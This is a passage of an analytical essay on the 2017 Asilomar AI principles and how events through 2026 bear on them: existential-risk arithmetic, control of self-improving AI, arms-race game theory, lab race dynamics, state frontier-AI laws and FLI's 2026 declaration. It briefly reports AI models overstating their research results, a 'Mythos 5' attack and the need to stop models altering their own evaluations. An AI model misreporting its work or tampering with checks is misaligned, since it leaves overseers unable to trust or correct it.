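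It is harder to know whether a risk is really that small. Price recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If people can differ by a factor of a thousand over a vehicle that had already flown, nobody can be confident that the risk from a kind of machine that does not exist yet is 1 in 100 million, a figure Lin used only as an illustration. At a probability of 1%, the expected toll is 80 million deaths among people alive today, which is serious even without counting future generations.

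### Should attention follow the size of a risk?

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the formula for a different reason. He was not among the fifteen interviewees, but Conn quotes him in the article on Risks. He argued that attention should be proportional to how useful it is expected to be, not to the size of the risk. A smaller risk can deserve more work if people can do something about it.

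Suppose asteroid strikes have an expected toll of 10 million deaths and faults in hospital software have an expected toll of 10,000. Under the Risks principle, asteroids should get a thousand times as much effort. But suppose a research team could either reduce the asteroid toll by one part in 100,000, saving 100 lives on average, or reduce the hospital toll by a tenth, saving 1,000. The team would do ten times as much good by working on hospital software.

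The answer can change as work proceeds. Once the first team has fixed the easiest faults, a second team might prevent only 1% of the remaining 9,000 hospital deaths, or 90, in which case it should work on asteroids instead. Under Soares's rule, the next team or the next million dollars should go where it would help most, so planners have to keep recalculating where that is.

The rule is better than the one in the principle, but it is harder to apply because people often cannot tell whether a problem is solvable until they have worked on it. Ermon told Conn that the technical sessions at Asilomar were "like the beginning of a new research area", and early work in a new area is valuable partly because it helps show whether the problem can be solved.

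AI also differs from an asteroid in that people would create the danger themselves, so they could decide not to build a superintelligence even if no research could make one safe. Soares noted that the principle leaves out two related claims: that people should, whenever possible, avoid actions that carry an appreciable existential risk, and that many ways of designing superhumanly capable AI, including the default ones, carry such a risk.

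Soares suggested a version with "more teeth". It says that machines at least as good as people at learning and planning across many real-world domains pose "enormous global accident risks" if people mishandle them, so developing them requires extraordinary care. It also calls for enough trust between research groups that nobody feels pressure to rush. This version drops the arithmetic that Lin objected to and tells readers what the danger is. But it might not have passed at Asilomar, where each principle needed 90% support. Weld signed the actual principles although he was uneasy that they hinted AI had a significant chance of being an existential risk, and he would have found it much harder to accept wording that stated the danger outright.

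### Knight Capital and AlphaGo

Weld thought the immediate risk from an AI system depended less on its intelligence than on its autonomy, by which he meant its power to act on the world and the constraints on its behaviour. He noted that an automated trading system at the firm Knight Capital was much less intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, but lost $440 million in 45 minutes. AlphaGo could only choose moves in a game, and Weld said that it "hasn't and can't hurt anyone".

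The example shows that a disaster does not require intelligence, but intelligence still matters because a more capable system can do more with the same effectors. A much weaker program could not have carried out the Mythos 5 attack, even with the same internet access. An internet connection therefore becomes a more powerful effector as models improve, even if nobody changes the permissions.

Weld's proposals would help with both near and distant dangers. He wanted more research on machine learning systems that can explain what they have learned, so that a doctor could ask why a program recommends a treatment. He told the Future of Life Institute that an explanation always simplifies, so a system has to judge what its listener needs and answer follow-up questions. The same ability would let people check whether a robot had correctly worked out their goals. Weld called superhuman AI a distraction,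 but he also discussed ways to guard against it. He thought that narrow systems with superhuman abilities could counterbalance any AGI, and he mentioned a proposal by the researcher Oren Etzioni for AI "guardians" that monitor other AI systems.

### What would "strict" control of self-improving AI involve?

The Recursive Self-Improvement principle (22) applies to AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". Such systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". "Must" is stronger than the "should" used in most of the other principles.

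This is one of the principles Conn never asked about, and only two passing remarks in the interviews come close to addressing it. Schneider worried about a superintelligence rewriting its own code, which people might not understand even to begin with. She expected market forces to keep pushing machines towards greater intelligence, making them harder to control. Weld mentioned that AI systems might be able to build other AI systems "someday in the distant future".

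The first difficulty with Principle 22 is deciding when it applies. If a company's staff use one model to help build the next, the company as a whole can form a self-improvement loop even if no single program is "designed" to improve itself. Each model can look like an ordinary programming tool. A strict reading of "designed" would therefore exclude the most likely route to self-improvement.

Controls would also have to keep up with the process. Developers would need to test each new model before it helped to build its successor, since a safe result for one version is little evidence that the next is safe. They would have to stop a model from altering the tests or records that people use to judge it. To limit self-replication, they would need to control the computers that could run copies. Someone would need the authority to halt the work during testing, which matters most when progress is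 fast and a halt is expensive.

Two years after Asilomar, nobody had a settled method for the testing. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (2019), the researcher Ramana Kumar said there was "still quite a lot of conceptual confusion" about the issues. Kumar thought some of the most useful work was to try different concepts in various settings and see whether the results were coherent. That is sensible advice for a young field, but it falls well short of strict control measures.

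### AI research by AI in 2026

By 2026 AI was helping to build AI, though the evidence on how much is mixed. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and an internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate.

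AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much. If programming takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 82% as long as before. People still have to choose the experiments, wait for the results and interpret them.

The following month DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. Both statements could be true if research is getting harder and AI help only keeps the pace steady. There is still some tension between them, because in October the company had credited the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more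 computing power and organisational investment.

Progress at Anthropic seems to have accelerated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. It also estimated that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase.

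AI has been worse at producing new research ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. A company that relied on those write-ups would have been misled about how fast it was progressing, which matters for control as well as for speed.

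What Weld placed in the "distant future" therefore arrived in less than ten years, although people still do much of the work. The evidence does not show that self-improvement has become "rapid" in the sense of Principle 22, but the principle does not define the word, and a twofold increase at one leading company is enough to make that a practical problem.

### Who was right about the near and the far?

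Avoiding strong assumptions about upper limits on AI capabilities was good advice. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in October of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Anyone who assumed in 2017 that machines would never produce original mathematics would have planned badly.

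So Weld was too relaxed about the timing, but his worry about jobs was reasonable. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports a finding by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and they name AI only as a possible cause. The gap alone cannot show how much AI contributed. The pattern also differs from what Walsh expected in 2017, when he gave truck and taxi drivers as examples of workers at severe risk.

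None of this shows that concern about superintelligence distracted people from unemployment, which was the central part of Weld's complaint. He applauded support for AGI research and never said what it had displaced. Selman told Conn that technology and unemployment had barely come up during the recent American election. Few voters can have been preoccupied with superintelligence, which suggests that the neglect had another cause.

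## Could the principles change what companies and governments do?

Weld "fervently" hoped there would be no arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, but the principle against one bothered him because it seemed to have no "operational form". "It takes two people to race," he said in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017). If a race starts, each side can blame the other and insist it is only making its own weapons more accurate. The principle doesn't specify what either side would have to stop doing, so nobody can show that anyone has broken it.

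### The arms race as a game

A small game shows why good intentions may not be enough. Two states each choose whether to hold back or arm. The invented numbers give the value of each outcome to state A, then to state B.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint, but the worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other arms. The right choice therefore depends on p, the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so holding back is better only when p is above two-thirds. A state that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from arming, so it arms. If the rival reasons the same way, both arm and get 2 each instead of 4.

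Selman told Conn that whether a race should be avoided is a different question from whether it can be, and that the second may be much harder to answer. In this game, both states already agree that they should avoid a race. Selman thought the principle's main value was in getting countries to talk about the risks, as they had about nuclear and biological weapons. Dragan assumed that avoiding a race would require international treaties.

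A treaty would help here if it made each side more confident in the other. If inspections raised p from 60% to 80%, holding back would be worth 3.2 and arming 2.8. Autonomy is hard to inspect, though, because whether a drone needs human approval for each strike may depend only on its software. Governments can also have reasons to keep rivals uncertain. Conn quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, who wanted competitors "to wonder what's behind the black curtain". This uncertainty may deter an attack, but it also lowers p.

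The game changes if a state would rather be the only one armed than have both hold back. If arming alone is worth 5 instead of 3, arming is the better choice whatever the rival does. Reassurance is then useless, and a treaty would need penalties big enough to make cheating worse than complying.

### Geneva, November 2026

When Conn wrote about the principle in March 2017, the United Nations had recently agreed to begin formal discussions, and she expected them to lead to negotiations on a ban or restrictions. Almost ten years later, those negotiations had not begun. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon, ended a conference in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government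 experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

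*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of the final night in Geneva. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account is partisan. At about two in the morning, the draft still had states negotiating an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the negotiators had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions and restrictions, which were the kind of operational content Weld had complained the Asilomar principle lacked.

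ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement to hold more talks a significant achievement. Max Tegmark, a founder of FLI, complained that states had only agreed to talk about the issue "for the 14th year". Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. If so, states could still adopt rules before the weapons become common.

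A state that feared only being left unarmed would have good reason to want a treaty with inspections. That the two powers resist even negotiating one suggests that they value their freedom of action more than the protection it would give, or that they doubt inspections could work. The other states could write a treaty outside the convention, as Løvold recommends, but it would not bind the countries most able to pursue an arms race.

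### Norms before incentives

The Research Culture and Race Avoidance principles are about people who build AI, and Greene thought norms could influence these people a lot. In *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* (Conn, 2017), he accepted that the principles "are not legally binding", but he wanted a culture, expectations and institutions in place "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise". This makes sense, because people agree to a rule more easily when they don't yet know what they will have to give up to follow it, and the first person to break an established norm has to explain why.

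Craw thought the Research Culture principle might work better in universities than in companies, which compete for advantage. Schneider expected that some organisations, including governments, would ignore it. She suggested that regulators could deal with domestic offenders, but they could not do the same with foreign governments. Havens loved the principle but said the next sentence should be "Give me a next step to make that happen."

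Lin doubted that there was anyone for the norms to bind. "There is no AI community," he told Conn, only a "Frankenstein-stitching" of programmers, roboticists, data scientists and others. Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, was much more hopeful. He pointed to lively conferences, joint projects between universities and industry, and bloggers who criticize bad practice. Companies were publishing more of their research, and skilled researchers were so scarce that they could make strong demands about openness and which projects they worked on.

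Avin and Lin could both have been right, since people can publish in the same journals without agreeing on what is safe. Avin's point about bargaining power is more useful because researchers could use that power to enforce the norms. But the power is greatest when researchers act together, which is harder if Lin was right. It also depends on researchers staying scarce. If AI takes over enough of the coding, companies will need fewer people and have less reason to give in to them.

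### Is cutting corners selfish?

The opportunity Greene saw to set norms may already have been passing. Ten days later, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quoted Musk as saying that companies "kind of have to race" or a competitor "will crush you". In the same article, Greene called cutting corners on safety "really just an act of selfishness", arguing that the only reason to race at the expense of safety is to expect a disproportionate share of the benefits.

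Musk's remark does not refute the accusation, since a company that endangers the public to survive is still putting its own good first. But it makes the accusation less useful, because a company that heeds it may go under and leave the market to less careful rivals. Craw thought Race Avoidance would be difficult to police except "by people accepting the principle", but people who accept it need the least policing. Havens hoped the conflict was smaller than it looked, since time spent on safety standards can produce a better product and more trust. That helps only if customers can recognise the safer product and are willing to wait for it.

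A developer that distrusts its rivals can have an unselfish reason to race, so Greene is wrong that selfishness is the only reason. Suppose a developer believes that working carefully would carry a 5% risk of disaster but would be too slow to win, and that its rival would win instead with a system that carries a 20% risk. If the developer believes it could win by cutting corners, with a 10% risk, then by its own estimates racing would halve the danger to everyone. It would race even if it had no interest in money or fame.

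The rival may think the same about the developer. If both would be careful if they trusted each other, their distrust raises the risk from 5% to 10% because it leads both to cut corners. As in the arms race, the remedy is a way for each side to check what the other is doing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has now publicly used similar reasoning. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as rejecting a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei also cites AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. His company profits from being at the front, so an outsider cannot tell how much of his motive is distrust and how much is what Greene described. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would instead pause first, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown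 with China, and resume only if that fails.

### Who owns the gains, and the data?

Greene also wanted people to commit early to the Shared Benefit principle, under which AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible. In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018), he says that some person, company or nation will get powerful AI first, and that under the principle, "It's not yours." People who don't know whether they will be the owner have a selfish reason to agree, as they do to buy insurance. The difficulty comes once the winner is known and has to hand something over. The principle contains no tax, trust or authority that would force the winner to share.

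In *Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality* (Conn, 2017), Bengio argued that even the winner should care about sharing the benefits of AI, because misuse is much more likely in a society with a lot of violence and inequality. He called sharing the benefits "very central to the safety question". He offered no evidence for this, and a rich society with little inequality could still have people who misuse AI. Still, his argument connects safety with sharing the benefits, which the list of principles treats separately. Yampolskiy worried about the reverse effect, in which early access to AI makes the rich richer and helps dictators stay in power.

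Banavar agreed with the Shared Prosperity principle but wanted it to say that prosperity from AI should be "available as an opportunity to the broadest population" rather than "shared broadly". His wording removes the promise of a result. If a company replaced 1,000 workers and offered all of them free retraining, it could satisfy Banavar's version even if only 200 found work that paid as well. Rossi, his colleague at IBM, likewise connected the principle with IBM's efforts to retrain people. If Yampolskiy was right that all jobs will disappear, an opportunity to earn would be worth very little, and people would need a share of the prosperity itself.

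Lin objected that Shared Benefit, like the word "beneficial", assumes consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. A consequentialist might approve of torturing a few people if everyone else gained more happiness than those few lost. His warning is fair if the principle is read alone, but under the Human Values principle, AI should also be compatible with human dignity and rights. Greene's argument doesn't depend on consequentialism, because "It's not yours" is a claim about who is entitled to something, whatever the total benefit.

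The interviewees agreed most readily on Personal Privacy, the principle that people should be able to access, manage and control the data they generate. Weld said that "now is the time to insist" on this, and Walsh was surprised that Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance had not caused more fallout. Their reasons differed. Yampolskiy feared that dictatorships would target citizens precisely, while Rossi, whose employer needed data, warned that people would stop sharing it if they did not trust companies. Conn's example of the retailer Target, which worked out that a teenager was pregnant before her family knew, shows a gap in the principle's wording. The girl generated the shopping records, but control over "the data they generate" may not cover the conclusion the company drew from them. Banavar came closest to addressing this gap when he claimed a fundamental right over the "persona"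 that AI builds of someone.

### Were the authors too narrow a group?

Agreement among experts also doesn't show that anyone else has reason to accept the principles. In *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, published in the *Guardian* on 1 February 2017, Stilgoe and Maynard called the content of the principles "good stuff" but "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie". As the title suggests, they wanted the argument to move beyond the conference.

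A few more invitations would fix Hibbard's complaint that FLI had left out particular AI researchers, but not Stilgoe and Maynard's complaint. Asilomar's guests had expertise on what AI might do, but no special authority to decide how to share its profits or how much risk to impose on other people. Conn's closing questions invited readers to join the discussion but didn't give them a vote.

### Laws with deadlines and fines

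In 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution supporting the 23 principles, but it required nothing of companies. The state's later law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

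These laws have the operational form that Weld found lacking in the principles. For example, it is easy to check whether a report arrived within 72 hours. Whistleblower protection gives the ethically minded researchers Avin described firmer support than their market value does, and audits could give each developer some evidence about how careful its rivals are.

The penalties are weak, however. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. That would do little to deter a company that expected to gain much more by breaking the law. The laws' resemblance to principles such as Failure Transparency is poor evidence that Asilomar caused them, since lawmakers in 2025 and 2026 could see AI systems for themselves.

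### Two offers to slow down

Companies have also made their own promises. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September. This time he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

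Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is some evidence against Musk's view, since a company that had to race could not have stopped to improve its safety. But the delay was a small concession. Lifland and his colleagues estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and its decision did not bind anyone else.

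On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a proposal closer to the Race Avoidance principle, because it depended on cooperation. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The dispute is a technical version of Weld's complaint, since companies cannot keep to a limit, or catch each other breaking it, until they agree on what to measure.

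Amodei does not rely on goodwill either, and proposes five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The speed limit is a more definite version of the "strict" controls in Principle 22, though someone would still have to decide what the limit is.

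### FLI's move from principles to prohibition

FLI had lost faith in voluntary restraint well before that. In 2023 it called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) supports a moratorium on superintelligence that would last at least 15 years, and until developers can offer provable safety guarantees and people around the world have had a real say. It calls regulation the only mechanism that can provide the necessary oversight, and criticises company policies that rely on "a voluntary self-pause under intense competitive pressure". The same page still lists the Asilomar principles among FLI's achievements and calls them some of the most influential in the field.

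The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes several of the 2017 principles, one of them almost word for word.

| Subject | Asilomar principles, 2017 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating decisions | People choose "how and whether" to do it | The same words, plus the power to override AI systems and shut them down |
| Prosperity from AI | Share it broadly | Share it broadly, avoid monopolies and refuse bailouts |
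| Personal data | Access, manage and control the data people generate | Access, correct and delete it, including from training sets and inferences |
| Harm by an AI system | Be able to find out why | Be able to find out why and who is responsible |
| Responsibility of builders | A stake in the moral implications | Legal liability, with criminal penalties for some executives |
| Self-improving AI | Strict safety and control measures | No systems designed to improve themselves autonomously |
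| Superintelligence | Only for the benefit of all humanity | Prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

The line on personal data closes the gap in the Target example. The declaration has no counterpart to the Research Culture principle, and it calls for independent standards and oversight, "not industry self-regulation", rather than cooperation between developers. It also requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work and civic life, which addresses part of Stilgoe and Maynard's criticism. The FLI meeting in New Orleans that January brought together a broader group than Asilomar had, including people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, churches and parents' groups. Attendance was still by invitation, though. Signatories agree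 only with "the spirit" of the principles, so the declaration itself is not binding.

The new list has no rule on autonomous weapons, apart from one against AI systems that can control weapons of mass destruction. But in September 2026 FLI co-sponsored a forum on autonomous weapons in New York, where ministers and UN officials urged states to start treaty negotiations in Geneva, according to a notice now at the foot of Conn's 2017 article.
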